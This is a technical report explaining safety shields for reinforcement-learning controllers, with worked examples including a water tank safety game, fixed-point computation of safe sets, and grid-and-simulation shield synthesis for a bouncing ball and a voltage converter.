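# Shields for Learned Controllers: Safety Guarantees, and Shielding Before or After Learning

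## What a shield is and where it can be placed

A shield is a component that restricts or replaces a controller's actions so that the controller keeps a stated safety rule. Engineers compute the shield from the rule and a model of the environment, without needing to know how the controller works inside. This is most of a shield's appeal, because the controllers usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions work well. The result is often a neural network that people cannot interpret. Such controllers can perform very well on average, but they have no worst-case guarantee, which is a problem when they control a car or a power converter.

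### What the agent learns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At every step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The agent also receives a reward $r$ (or a cost, which is a reward with the opposite sign). A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

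Many algorithms get there through Q-values. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, the standard textbook method, starts with arbitrary estimates and adjusts one of them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the new one from the latest step, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap the agent closes in one update. Once the estimates have settled, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Before that it has to explore, for instance by acting at random in a small fraction of steps. Exploration creates the first safety problem, because an agent that does not yet know which actions cause a crash may well take one of them.

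*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the setting with a bouncing ball. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a bounce. The state is the ball's height and velocity. Every tenth of a second, the controller either hits the ball or leaves it alone. A hit carries a penalty of 1 and reaches the ball only at a height of 4 metres or more. Each bounce removes a random share of the ball's speed, and the ball counts as dead once it lies almost still on the floor. The task is to keep it alive for two minutes with as few hits as possible.

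### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

Putting safety in the reward, the obvious way to get it, does not guarantee it. Brorholt and colleagues set a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball, but their learning tool still produced an unsafe strategy, which needs about 48 hits in two minutes.

This can happen because the learner optimises an average, which lets it trade accidents against other penalties. If the penalty is 1 for a hit and 1,000 for losing the ball, skipping a hit improves the average whenever it raises the chance of losing the ball by less than about one in a thousand. A larger penalty for losing the ball lowers that threshold but doesn't remove the trade-off. A real learner also only approximates the optimum, because it learns from a finite number of runs in which rare accidents hardly appear.

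*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) adds some less obvious pitfalls. A hand-written reward can overlook a detail, which lets the agent earn a high score by behaving unsafely. Even with a correct reward, the trained agent may meet states unlike any it saw in training. It can also act safely but ignore the task.

Brorholt and colleagues tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on five systems and found that higher values improved safety without guaranteeing it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car with a penalty for hitting walls, but without a shield it was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In one of their grid worlds, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the top reward that their shielded robot did, so a heavy penalty can also reduce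 performance. Penalties have the advantage of requiring no model of the environment, and Krasowski and colleagues see a lot of potential for such methods where an unsafe action does no major damage.

### Which rules a shield can enforce

Shields mostly enforce safety properties, which are rules of the form "something bad never happens". Formally, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the violation. "The water level never falls below one litre" is a safety property. So is "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", although checking it requires some memory of the past. The standard solution is to include that memory in the state, so that breaking the rule always means entering a state marked unsafe.

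A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a drone reaching its destination. No finite flight proves that the drone will never arrive, so it is hard to say when a shield should intervene. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how a shield can keep the drone out of states from which it can no longer reach its destination, such as those with too little battery left. This ensures arrival only under further assumptions about the agent, such as that it keeps exploring and eventually tries every action the shield allows.

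### From supervisors to shields

The idea of a separate component that forbids actions is much older than the name "shield". In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham studied supervisors for processes that move from event to event. A supervisor can block some events but not others. Given a set of legal event sequences, they reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of sequences within it. A supervisor that allows this largest set forbids no more than necessary.

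*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shield for hardware designs too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road. The full controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, and it may be infeasible to prove anything about it. Only a few rules are critical: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both lights turn red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both are briefly red before green passes from one road to the other. The shield monitors the controller's inputs and outputs and overwrites any output that would break one of these rules.

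Bloem and colleagues set two requirements for a shield. Correctness means that the controller and shield together satisfy the rules, even if the controller alone sometimes breaks them. Minimum interference means that the shield deviates from the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could trivially satisfy the rules by holding all traffic lights at red forever.

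Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents. Their shield has to act early, because a car already at the edge of a cliff cannot brake in time. In their example, a water tank holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second and possibly nothing flows out, and once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since at 94 the next three seconds could fill the tank. Finding all such thresholds requires solving a game against the environment. The solution gives a safe set, which consists of the states from which the controller can avoid every unsafe state forever, together with the actions that are certain to keep it in that set.

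Minimum interference also has a more precise meaning here. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield forbids an action, there is an environment consistent with the model and all observations so far in which taking that action leaves a non-zero probability of violation, whatever the agent does afterwards.

### Correct by design, given a model

Authors often call shields "correct by design", meaning that a shield's safety follows from a proof about how engineers construct it and doesn't have to be established by testing afterwards. The proof covers any agent, well trained or not, but not every environment.

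The model behind a shield is normally an abstraction, a simplified, finite description that keeps only what matters for safety. For the proof to carry over to the real system, the abstraction has to allow everything that the real system can do. If it allows more than that, the guarantee still holds, but the shield is more cautious than it needs to be. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, once the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, their game counts as won for the controller and the shield has no further obligations. The review in *Communications of the ACM* gives the more practical example of a shield that can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

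In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) independently reached a related design that uses a theorem prover instead of the game. As long as reality matches the model, their agent learns freely among control choices that the prover has verified. Their treatment of a mismatch is distinctive. When the agent detects one, it gives up on efficiency and tries to learn its way back to a part of the state space that the model describes. This seems sensible, though the proof of safety no longer applies while the agent is outside the model.

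### Two meanings of "pre" and "post"

The literature distinguishes pre-shields from post-shields, and unfortunately it uses the words for two different distinctions.

For Alshiekh and colleagues, who write "preemptive" and "post-posed", and for the review in *Communications of the ACM*, the words refer to the order of events within a single time step. Write $\nu(s)$ for the set of actions that the shield permits in state $s$. A pre-shield hands $\nu(s)$ to the agent, which chooses from it. A post-shield waits for the agent's choice $a$ and then sends on

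$$\sigma_{\text{post}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \nu(s),\\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ picks some replacement from $\nu(s)$. Clearer names for these two mechanisms are masking and correction, and each occasion on which the shield replaces the agent's action is an intervention. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the choice of $f$ to the user. It could be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the permitted action with the highest Q-value.

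*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that both mechanisms follow directly from the most permissive strategy, which, in each state, allows every action that is certain to keep the system in the safe set. Masking requires an agent that accepts a list of permitted actions as input, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a "pre-shield-ready" agent. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept one. Correction works with any agent, including one that has stopped learning and receives no information about the shield.

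Brorholt and colleagues use "pre-shield" and "post-shield" differently, to mark the stage at which the shield is added. Their pre-shield is active during learning, so the agent trains only on permitted actions. Their post-shield is added after learning and corrects the finished controller. Their comparison therefore changes both the stage and the mechanism.

The two distinctions are independent. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields of either mechanism can operate in training or in deployment, and their own is a correcting shield for deployment. That leaves four combinations:

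| | Shield active in training and afterwards | Shield added after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Masking** | Pre-shielding in Brorholt and colleagues; preemptive shielding in Alshiekh and colleagues | A finished table of Q-values from which the agent may pick only permitted actions |
| **Correction** | Post-posed shielding during learning in Alshiekh and colleagues; action replacement in Krasowski and colleagues | Post-shielding in Brorholt and colleagues; the shield of Jin and colleagues |

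In the right-hand column, the rows can produce identical behavior. If a finished controller always picks the action with the highest Q-value, masking makes it pick the permitted action with the highest Q-value. Correction replaces the controller's choice only when that choice is not permitted. If $f$ selects the replacement by the controller's own Q-values, correction therefore gives the same action as masking in every state. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* includes this variant of post-shielding. No similar choice of $f$ removes the difference between the columns, because an agent that trained behind a shield has had different experiences from one that did not.

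Mixing up the two meanings can make compatible results seem contradictory. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing unsafe actions worked best on average in their benchmark. Every method in the benchmark was active during training, so it did not test adding a shield afterwards. A reader who classes replacement as "post-shielding" will wrongly conclude that this result contradicts Brorholt and colleagues, who found that pre-shielding beat post-shielding.

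From here on, pre-shielding and post-shielding refer to the stage at which the shield is introduced, as they do in Brorholt and colleagues. In pre-shielding, the agent chooses only among actions the shield permits, both during and after training. In post-shielding, the agent trains without the shield, which is added later to correct the finished controller. When only the order of events within a time step matters, this report uses the terms masking and correction.

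In pre-shielding, the shield has to stay on after training, because an agent trained with unsafe actions masked has never tried them and so has no learned reason to avoid them. The shield also has to stay on if it corrected the agent's actions during training. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even when the agent is punished for each unsafe proposal, its final policy may still contain unsafe actions.

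## How a shield is computed by solving a safety game

Pre-shielding and post-shielding both need the set $\nu(s)$ of permitted actions for every state $s$. To compute it, Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule as an automaton and combine it with an abstraction of the environment. They then treat the result as a game against the environment and work backwards from the violations to find every state from which the controller cannot guarantee avoiding one. Their example of a 100-litre water tank, in which the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, is small enough to work through in full.

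With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow into the tank per second, and with the valve closed nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second in either case, so the level changes by 0 to +2 litres per second while the valve is open and by −1 to 0 while it is closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. The learning agent has the separate task of saving energy used by a heater that keeps the water warm. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way that the designers do not know, and the shield is computed without any model of heating.

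### Writing the rule as an automaton

Alshiekh and colleagues state the rule in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events. The operator $G$ means "at every step from now on", and $X$ means "at the next step". For the tank, with one step per second, the rule has four parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level} > 0)\\
\wedge\;&G(\text{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\;&G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
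\wedge\;&G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The third line applies when the valve is open now and closed one second later. The valve must then stay closed for two more seconds, three in total. The fourth line is the same requirement for opening.

Standard methods turn a safety rule of this kind into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads one observation and one action per step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. The tank's automaton has to track the valve setting and how many more seconds that setting must last (zero, one or two), which gives six combinations. It only needs to distinguish three ranges of water level, in whole litres: below 1, 1 to 99, and above 99. The controller has to keep the level in the middle range.

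### Letting the environment play as an adversary

The abstraction is a second automaton, which describes how the tank's level can change but doesn't include probabilities. If the level is 50 and the valve is open, the next level can be 50, 51 or 52. If the valve is closed, it can be 49 or 50.

The safety game runs both automata side by side, so each of its states pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the abstraction. At every step, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if the play never reaches the error state. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues get a game with 602 states, about what one would expect from six valve conditions combined with roughly a hundred water levels, plus two special states. The special states are the error state and a state for the case in which the abstraction turns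 out to be wrong.

The game treats the environment as an adversary so that the controller must stay safe whatever happens, even though most environments are not hostile. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a drone in a grid cell next to a building. The drone can fly north or east, but in both cases the wind may carry it into the building. The cell is therefore dangerous even though it is unoccupied. Because a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one, the shield can be very cautious. For this reason, shields that accept a limited risk keep the probabilities in the model. The worst-case game is still used, however. Pranger and Könighofer set the permitted risk to zero in a grid world where an opponent tries to catch the agent.

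### Removing dangerous states

Let $F$ be the set of game states in which the controller has not broken the rule, and write $s \xrightarrow{a} s'$ if action $a$ in state $s$ can lead to state $s'$. The computation starts with $W_0 = F$ and repeats one operation:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i \;:\; \exists a\; \forall s'\; (s \xrightarrow{a} s' \Rightarrow s' \in W_i) \,\}$$

Each round keeps a state if the controller has at least one action that leads only to states kept so far, however the environment replies. Every action must have at least one outcome in the model, because the formula would otherwise count an action with no outcomes as safe. The sets can only shrink and there are finitely many states, so the sets eventually stop changing. The final set is the safe set $W$, which many authors call the winning region.

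The safe set also has a definition that does not mention rounds. Brorholt and colleagues define it as the largest set that satisfies

$$W = F \cap \{\, s \;:\; \exists a\; \forall s'\; (s \xrightarrow{a} s' \Rightarrow s' \in W) \,\}$$

Such a set is a fixed point, because applying the operation to it gives the same set back. The word "largest" is necessary because the empty set also satisfies the equation. The rounds end at the largest solution because no round can remove a state that belongs to a solution. Every solution lies inside $F$, and each of its states has an action that is certain to stay in that solution.

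The computation can also track the states it removes, which *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) describes as the attractor of the unsafe states. After $i$ rounds, the attractor contains the states from which the environment can force a violation within $i$ steps.

Once the safe set is known, the most permissive strategy follows directly. For every state $s$ in $W$,

$$\nu(s) = \{\, a \;:\; \forall s'\; (s \xrightarrow{a} s' \Rightarrow s' \in W) \,\}$$

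At run time, the shield only keeps track of the current game state and looks up a list of actions.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that each safety rule has a best shield, the one that allows the most actions. It exists because safe shields can be merged. If two shields each keep the system in $W$, a shield that allows every action either of them allows also keeps it there.

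For liveness properties, there may be no best shield even when correct shields exist. *Towards Responsible AI* gives an example with two actions, $a$ and $b$, and the rule that the agent must take $a$ at least once. Any correct shield must eventually force $a$ if the agent keeps choosing $b$. But there is always an agent that would have taken $a$ by itself one step later, so the shield interfered with that agent unnecessarily. A shield that waited longer would have been better for that agent, but the same argument applies to that shield too.

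### The water tank in numbers

In the tank, the first round removes the states from which a violation could follow within one second. These are levels 98 and 99 when the valve has to stay open for one or two more seconds, because two more litres would overflow the tank, and level 1 when the valve has to stay closed. The second round removes levels 96 and 97 when the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, since the next second could bring the level to 98 or 99 with one second still to go. It also removes level 2 when the valve has to stay closed for two more seconds. The third round removes nothing, so the computation stops after removing only nine states.

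| Valve | Safe levels (litres) | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, free to open | 1–99 | Stay closed from 2 upwards; open up to 93 |
| Closed, one more second required | 2–99 | Stay closed |
| Closed, two more seconds required | 3–99 | Stay closed |
| Open, free to close | 1–99 | Stay open up to 97; close from 4 upwards |
| Open, one more second required | 1–97 | Stay open |
| Open, two more seconds required | 1–95 | Stay open |

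The two limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report, 93 and 4, follow from the table. If the controller opens the valve at 93, the level rises to at most 95, 97 and 99 over the next three seconds, and then the controller can close the valve. Opening it at 94 could lead to 96, 98 and 100. If the controller closes the valve at 4, the level falls to no lower than 3, 2 and 1, and then the controller can open the valve again. Closing it at 3 could empty the tank.

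A level of 94 with a closed valve is safe because the controller can leave the valve closed. The shield removes only the action of opening it.

A simpler safety filter that blocks only actions that could break the rule in the next step would act too late in the tank. Suppose the level is 97, and the valve is closed and free to open. Opening it brings the level to at most 99 within a second, so the filter permits it. The level may then be 99, with the valve locked open for two more seconds. Leaving the valve open could overflow the tank, and closing it would break the three-second rule, so no action is sure to satisfy the whole rule.

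Looking two seconds ahead still wrongly permits opening at 94 and 95. Looking three seconds ahead is enough for this tank, but an engineer would have to know that in advance, and a system with more inertia could require looking much further. The backward computation avoids having to choose how far to look, because it runs until there is nothing left to remove.

### Why the shield always has a safe action to offer

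The correctness proof must show that the shield always permits at least one action and that the system never leaves the safe set. Both follow from the fixed-point equation. If the system is in a state $s$ of $W$, the equation guarantees at least one action whose outcomes all lie in $W$, so $\nu(s)$ is not empty. Whichever permitted action the agent takes, the next state is also in $W$, and the same argument applies there. Since the rule still holds in every state of $W$, the run never breaks it. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states the underlying fact for games on graphs in general, which is that the states outside an attractor form a closed set that the player trying to reach the target cannot force the play to leave.

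The argument holds for any agent, but only if the starting state is in $W$, and $W$ may be empty. If each valve setting had to last 50 seconds instead of three, a newly opened valve could add 100 litres, so no level would be low enough to open it safely. The tank could also drain if the valve stayed closed forever or flood if it stayed open, so the backward computation would remove every state. No shield would then exist for the rule as written, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the safety requirements where possible.

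### Why every blocked action could be dangerous

The second proof concerns minimum interference. For any action the shield blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment in which that action is dangerous.

If the shield blocks an action, at least one of the action's outcomes lies outside $W$, from which the adversary can force a violation in finitely many steps. The real environment could behave randomly, giving equal probability to everything the abstraction allows at each step. Any finite sequence of events that the abstraction allows would then have a non-zero probability, including the sequence the adversary would have chosen. An agent that took the blocked action would therefore face a non-zero probability of a violation, whatever it did afterwards. The shield cannot rule out this environment, because it is consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far.

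In the tank example, suppose an agent tries to open the valve at 94 litres. In the random environment, each second adds 0, 1 or 2 litres with probability one third each, so the chance of three consecutive rises of 2 litres is $1/27$, or a little under 4%. In that case the agent cannot prevent the overflow, because closing the valve early would also break the rule. The real tank may never fill that fast for three seconds, but a shield computed only from the abstraction has to allow for it.

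The proof allows for blocked actions that would have done no harm. For example, an agent that opens the valve at 94 might safely close it again when the level reaches 97. *Towards Responsible AI* shows that such cases are a problem for an older definition of minimum interference, from 2017. Under that definition, a shield should leave alone any run that stays within the rule, including runs that pass through dangerous states and escape by luck. A correct shield cannot do this, because it must allow or block each action before the outcome is known.

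*Towards Responsible AI* replaces the older definition with one based on interference sets. A shield's interference set for an agent contains all situations in which the shield would block an action the agent might take. The thesis proves that the most permissive strategy gives a shield whose interference set is as small as possible for every agent at once. Exactly one masking shield has this property, but there can be several correcting shields that do, because the replacement action can be any action that a safe strategy would take. The choice of replacement affects what happens after an intervention, but not whether the shield intervenes in that state. The thesis acknowledges as a weakness that the definition treats all interventions equally, so a small steering correction counts as much as an emergency stop.

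### What happens outside the abstraction

Both proofs are about the game, and they carry over only to systems that the abstraction covers. For such a system, every real run corresponds to a play of the game, and a run that leaves the safe behavior would have to correspond to a play that leaves $W$. Brorholt and colleagues prove a result of this form for systems with continuous states, where the shield looks up which cell of a grid the current state falls into. (For such systems it can be very hard to work out which cells are reachable from which, and their own method estimates this from simulations.)

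The direction of an error in the abstraction matters a lot. If the tank's engineers are unsure about the pump and assume an inflow of up to 3 litres per second when the true maximum is 2, the shield blocks opening above 90 litres instead of 93, which is safe but overly cautious. If they instead assume a maximum of 1 litre per second, the shield permits opening at 96 litres, and three seconds at the true maximum raise the level to 102.

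The shield stops restricting the agent once the system does something that the abstraction rules out, such as when the level rises from 96 to 98 in one second. The game then counts as won. Alshiekh and colleagues implement this as a "paradise state" that the play never leaves, and the formula for $\nu$ permits every action there.

This construction prevents the adversary from using physically impossible moves, such as flooding a half-empty tank within a second. Without it, hardly any state would count as safe. But it is a poor plan for a real machine. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining a fallback for when the system ends up outside the safe set, such as braking, landing, or allowing only the least dangerous action. It seems sensible to use the same fallback when the system leaves the abstraction, since entering the paradise state is a clear sign that the model is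 wrong. However, the original proof does not cover the fallback.

The proofs also assume that the shield has access to the current state. If its observations arrive late, it must permit only actions that are safe in every state the system could have reached in the meantime. With a level reading that is one second old, for example, the controller could keep the valve open only up to a reading of 95 instead of 97, because the level may have risen by 2 litres since. *Towards Responsible AI* describes how to solve such games by adding the most recent actions to the state, which restores the guarantee but makes the game much larger.

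### What the computation costs

Repeating the operation on all states in every round would be wasteful, because a round may remove only one state. The usual algorithm instead keeps a counter for each state of the actions still available there. When it finds that a state is dangerous, it follows the transitions into that state backward and rules out the corresponding actions. A state whose counter reaches zero is dangerous too. The algorithm handles each transition at most once, so its running time is $O(m)$, where $m$ is the number of transitions. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) adds that the backward pass only needs to visit the transitions that lead into the attractor. In a game like the tank, where few states are dangerous, these are a small fraction of all transitions.

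Alshiekh and colleagues report that computing a shield took less than a second for the tank and at most two seconds for each of the grid worlds and the simulated car.

Solving the game takes time linear in its size, but each additional variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. If the shield had to coordinate the valves of two such tanks, the number of states would grow from about 600 to about 360,000, and a third tank would bring it to more than 200 million. The number of transitions grows even faster, because the possible outcomes of each step multiply as well.

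Finer resolution has a similar effect. Brorholt and colleagues divide the height and velocity of their bouncing ball into cells, and halving the cell width in both directions raises the number of cells from 900,000 to 3.6 million. In their model of one car following another, the same halving multiplies the number of cells by about eight, as expected with three continuous variables.

The rule also affects the size of the game, which is the product of the sizes of the two automata. For a simple rule such as "the level never leaves this range", the automaton has one state besides the error state, so the game is about as large as the abstraction. Rules that depend on earlier steps make the game larger. The three-second rule alone makes the tank's game about six times larger, and a longer required hold would add more valve conditions.

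The most effective remedy is to leave variables out of the abstraction, since those that matter for safety may be a small fraction of what the agent has to consider. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of the temperature and the drone's destination, which don't affect whether the drone hits a building. It can therefore be feasible to compute a shield for a system whose best policy is far too complex to compute. According to the same review, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

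## Building a shield from simulations

The backward computation in a safety game needs a finite list of states and, for each state and action, a list of the possible next states. An engineer can write down both lists for the water tank. The bouncing ball is harder because its height and velocity can take infinitely many values. Brorholt and colleagues therefore divide the heights and velocities into a grid and run simulations from every cell to find where the ball can go. Their method produces shields for systems that exact methods handle very slowly or not at all, but without a proof of safety.

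### Why the exact transitions are hard to compute

Between bounces, the ball moves continuously. If it starts at height $p$ (in metres) with upward velocity $v$ (in metres per second), its state after $t$ seconds is

$$F((p,v),t) = \left(p + vt - \tfrac{9.81}{2}t^2,\;\; v - 9.81t\right).$$

The ball's velocity jumps when it bounces off the floor and when it is hit. A bounce reverses the ball's direction and leaves it with a random share of its speed, between 85% and 97%. A hit sends the ball downwards. If the ball was falling more slowly than 4 metres per second, it now falls at 4 metres per second. If it was rising at speed $v$, it comes down at a random speed between $0.9v+4$ and $v+4$.

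To set up the game, an engineer has to know whether the ball can get from one cell of the grid to another within one control period, $P = 0.1$ seconds. A ball that the player leaves alone can get from cell $\mu$ to cell $\mu'$ if some starting state $(p,v)$ in $\mu$ fits one of two cases:

- The ball stays in the air for the whole period, and $F((p,v),P)$ lies in $\mu'$.
- The ball lands after $b$ seconds, where $b$ is at most $P$, with velocity $w$. It keeps a share $\beta$ of its speed, and after the rest of the period its state $F((0,-\beta w),\,P-b)$ lies in $\mu'$ for at least one possible value of $\beta$.

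Together the two cases make up a single logical formula, which assumes at most one bounce per period.

Some algorithms can decide every formula built from sums, products and comparisons of real numbers, but they may need doubly exponential time, and a fine grid has millions of cells. For models with trigonometric functions, such as those of a swinging pole, the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

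An engineer can also use reachability tools, which compute a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state, though it may include states that can't occur. A shield built from such sets keeps its safety guarantee, but computing them is slow even for the bouncing ball.

### What the grid guarantees

The method comes from a master's thesis by Brorholt (2022), *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*. The method divides the state space into cells of width $\gamma$ in every dimension. With $\gamma = 0.02$, for example, one cell contains all states with heights from 5.00 up to 5.02 metres and velocities from 3.00 up to 3.02 metres per second. In the exact grid model, action $a$ leads from cell $\mu$ to cell $\mu'$ if at least one state in $\mu$ has a possible next state in $\mu'$. A cell counts as safe at the start of the computation only if every state in it is safe. The backward computation then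 proceeds as for the water tank, with cells in place of states.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a safe strategy $\nu$ for the exact grid model gives a safe shield for the real system. In state $s$, the shield permits the actions $\nu([s])$, where $[s]$ is the cell that contains $s$.

To prove this, suppose the shield permits action $a$ in state $s$, and the system then moves to $s'$. By definition, the exact grid model contains a transition from $[s]$ to $[s']$ under $a$. Every real run therefore corresponds to a play of the game, which $\nu$ keeps inside the safe cells.

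### Replacing the exact transitions by samples

Since the exact transitions are out of reach, Brorholt and colleagues approximate them. They call this the "barbaric method", a name they credit to Oded Maler. For every cell and every action, their algorithm does the following:

1. It places $n$ evenly spaced starting points along each dimension of the cell. With $k$ variables this gives $n^k$ points, so 16 for the ball when $n = 4$.
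2. From each starting point, it applies the action and simulates the system for one control period.
3. It records the cell in which each simulation ends.

The recorded cells then serve as the list of possible outcomes. A grid of 3.6 million cells, with two actions and 16 starting points in each cell, requires about 115 million short simulations.

When a system is random, simulations from the same starting point can end in different places. To account for this, the algorithm can treat the random quantity as another dimension and sample it evenly too. If the engineer knows which random outcome is worst, the algorithm can use only that one. For the ball, the worst outcome of a bounce is the greatest possible loss of speed.

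The theorem no longer applies to a shield built from simulations, because its proof requires the model to contain every transition that the real system can make. A sampled model contains only the transitions that occurred in some simulation. If one is missing, the shield may permit an action that takes the system out of the safe set, perhaps into a state where no action can prevent a violation. This happened with the ball at $\gamma = 0.02$ and $n = 2$, when a randomly acting agent had an unsafe run despite the shield. With $n = 4$ or more, the same kind of test found no violation.

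### Two errors in opposite directions

Sampling makes the model too optimistic because it misses possible transitions, while the grid makes it too cautious by adding sequences of transitions that no real run could follow. In the game, if one state in a cell can reach a neighbouring cell, every state in that cell can. The adversary may then continue from any point in the new cell, including points the system could not have reached.

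*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a point circles the origin at a constant distance, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. A point that starts outside the disc can never touch it. On a grid with cells of width 1, however, any cell that overlaps the edge of the disc counts as entirely unsafe. The computation then removes every cell containing a state that moves into an unsafe cell. Repeating this step leaves no safe cells, even though nearly every starting point was harmless.

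In free flight the ball's mechanical energy stays constant, but in the game the adversary can pick the lowest-energy state in every cell the ball passes through, so the ball seems to lose a little energy at every step. This apparent loss is faster when the cells are wider. Brorholt found in the thesis that coarser grids gave more pessimistic shields, until no action was safe even at the start.

The two errors can interact, as they did in the industrial voltage converter that Brorholt and colleagues tested. This DC-DC boost converter turns 10 volts into 15 by repeatedly storing energy in an inductor and releasing it, and its output has to stay within half a volt of the target. On a grid with $\gamma = 0.05$, two starting points per dimension gave a shield that passed all its test runs. With three or four points per dimension, the computation classified the converter's initial state as unsafe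 and so produced no shield.

More simulations improved the model by adding true transitions between cells, but each added transition also gives the adversary another move. If the simulator is accurate, the exact grid model contains all the transitions found with $n = 3$, so the start must be unsafe in that model too. The shield from $n = 2$ therefore existed only because the sampling had missed some transitions, and the theorem could not support it.

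The shield's good test results suggest that the missing transitions mattered mostly for sequences that real runs never follow. Sampling too few transitions makes a shield too permissive, which happened to offset the excess restrictions caused by the coarse grid, but it would be unwise to rely on this. If adding samples makes a shield disappear, that is a sign that the grid is too coarse. A finer grid did solve the problem here. At $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the method found a shield with two, three and four points.

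### How many transitions the samples miss

Brorholt and colleagues measured the sampling error directly. They drew $10^8$ random states of the ball, with heights up to 15 metres and speeds up to 15 metres per second, took a random action in each, and checked whether the sampled model contained the resulting transition. With $n = 3$, the model contained more than 99% of the transitions for every cell width up to 1. Adding starting points improved the accuracy more than shrinking the cells did.

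If a model with 99% accuracy lacked 1% of the transitions, about a dozen of the 1,200 control periods in an ordinary two-minute run would involve a transition missing from the model. Most of these would do no harm, because a missed cell usually lies next to cells that the simulations did reach, and neighbouring cells mostly have the same permitted actions. Brorholt and colleagues likewise attribute the safe behavior in their tests partly to the abstraction's robustness to small errors.

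A miss is dangerous when the shield permits an action even though the overlooked cell lies outside the safe set. Such misses occur along the edge of the safe set. That edge is a small part of the state space, so these misses have little effect on an average over uniformly chosen states. The accuracy figure is useful for choosing $n$, but it does not measure safety.

### Simulation against exact reachability

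Brorholt and colleagues also built a shield for the ball with JuliaReach, a tool that computes sets guaranteed to contain every reachable state. They replaced the model's probabilities with free choices by the adversary. At $\gamma = 0.01$, sampling with $n = 4$ took 19 minutes and JuliaReach took 41 hours, about 130 times as long. The two shields were largely the same, but the JuliaReach shield was slightly more cautious.

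JuliaReach is slow partly because it advances in small time steps. It needed steps of 0.001 seconds, a hundred per control period, for every combination of cell and action. With steps of 0.002 seconds it finished in about 24 hours, but the sets it computed were so large that the starting state no longer counted as safe. On the coarser grid with $\gamma = 0.02$, it found no safe strategy.

The JuliaReach shield took 41 hours to compute, compared with 19 minutes for the one built from simulations, but only the JuliaReach shield is safe by construction. An engineer has to compute a shield only once, so waiting two days for a proof would be reasonable if every system were as simple as the ball. Brorholt and colleagues did not run JuliaReach on their other systems, so the comparison rests on a single example. But the ball has only two variables and linear equations of motion, which make it easy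 for exact methods, so I see little reason to expect the gap to narrow on harder systems.

The other systems have more variables or more complicated motion. In the cruise control model, one car follows another as closely as it can without crashing, while either car may brake or accelerate at any time. In the oil pump model, a pump has to keep the amount of oil in a tank between two limits while a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds with random deviations.

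| System | Cell width $\gamma$ | Cells | Points per dimension $n$ | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 2 | 2 min | Start judged unsafe |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 2, 3, 4 | 13, 23, 36 min | Shield |
| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | Shield |
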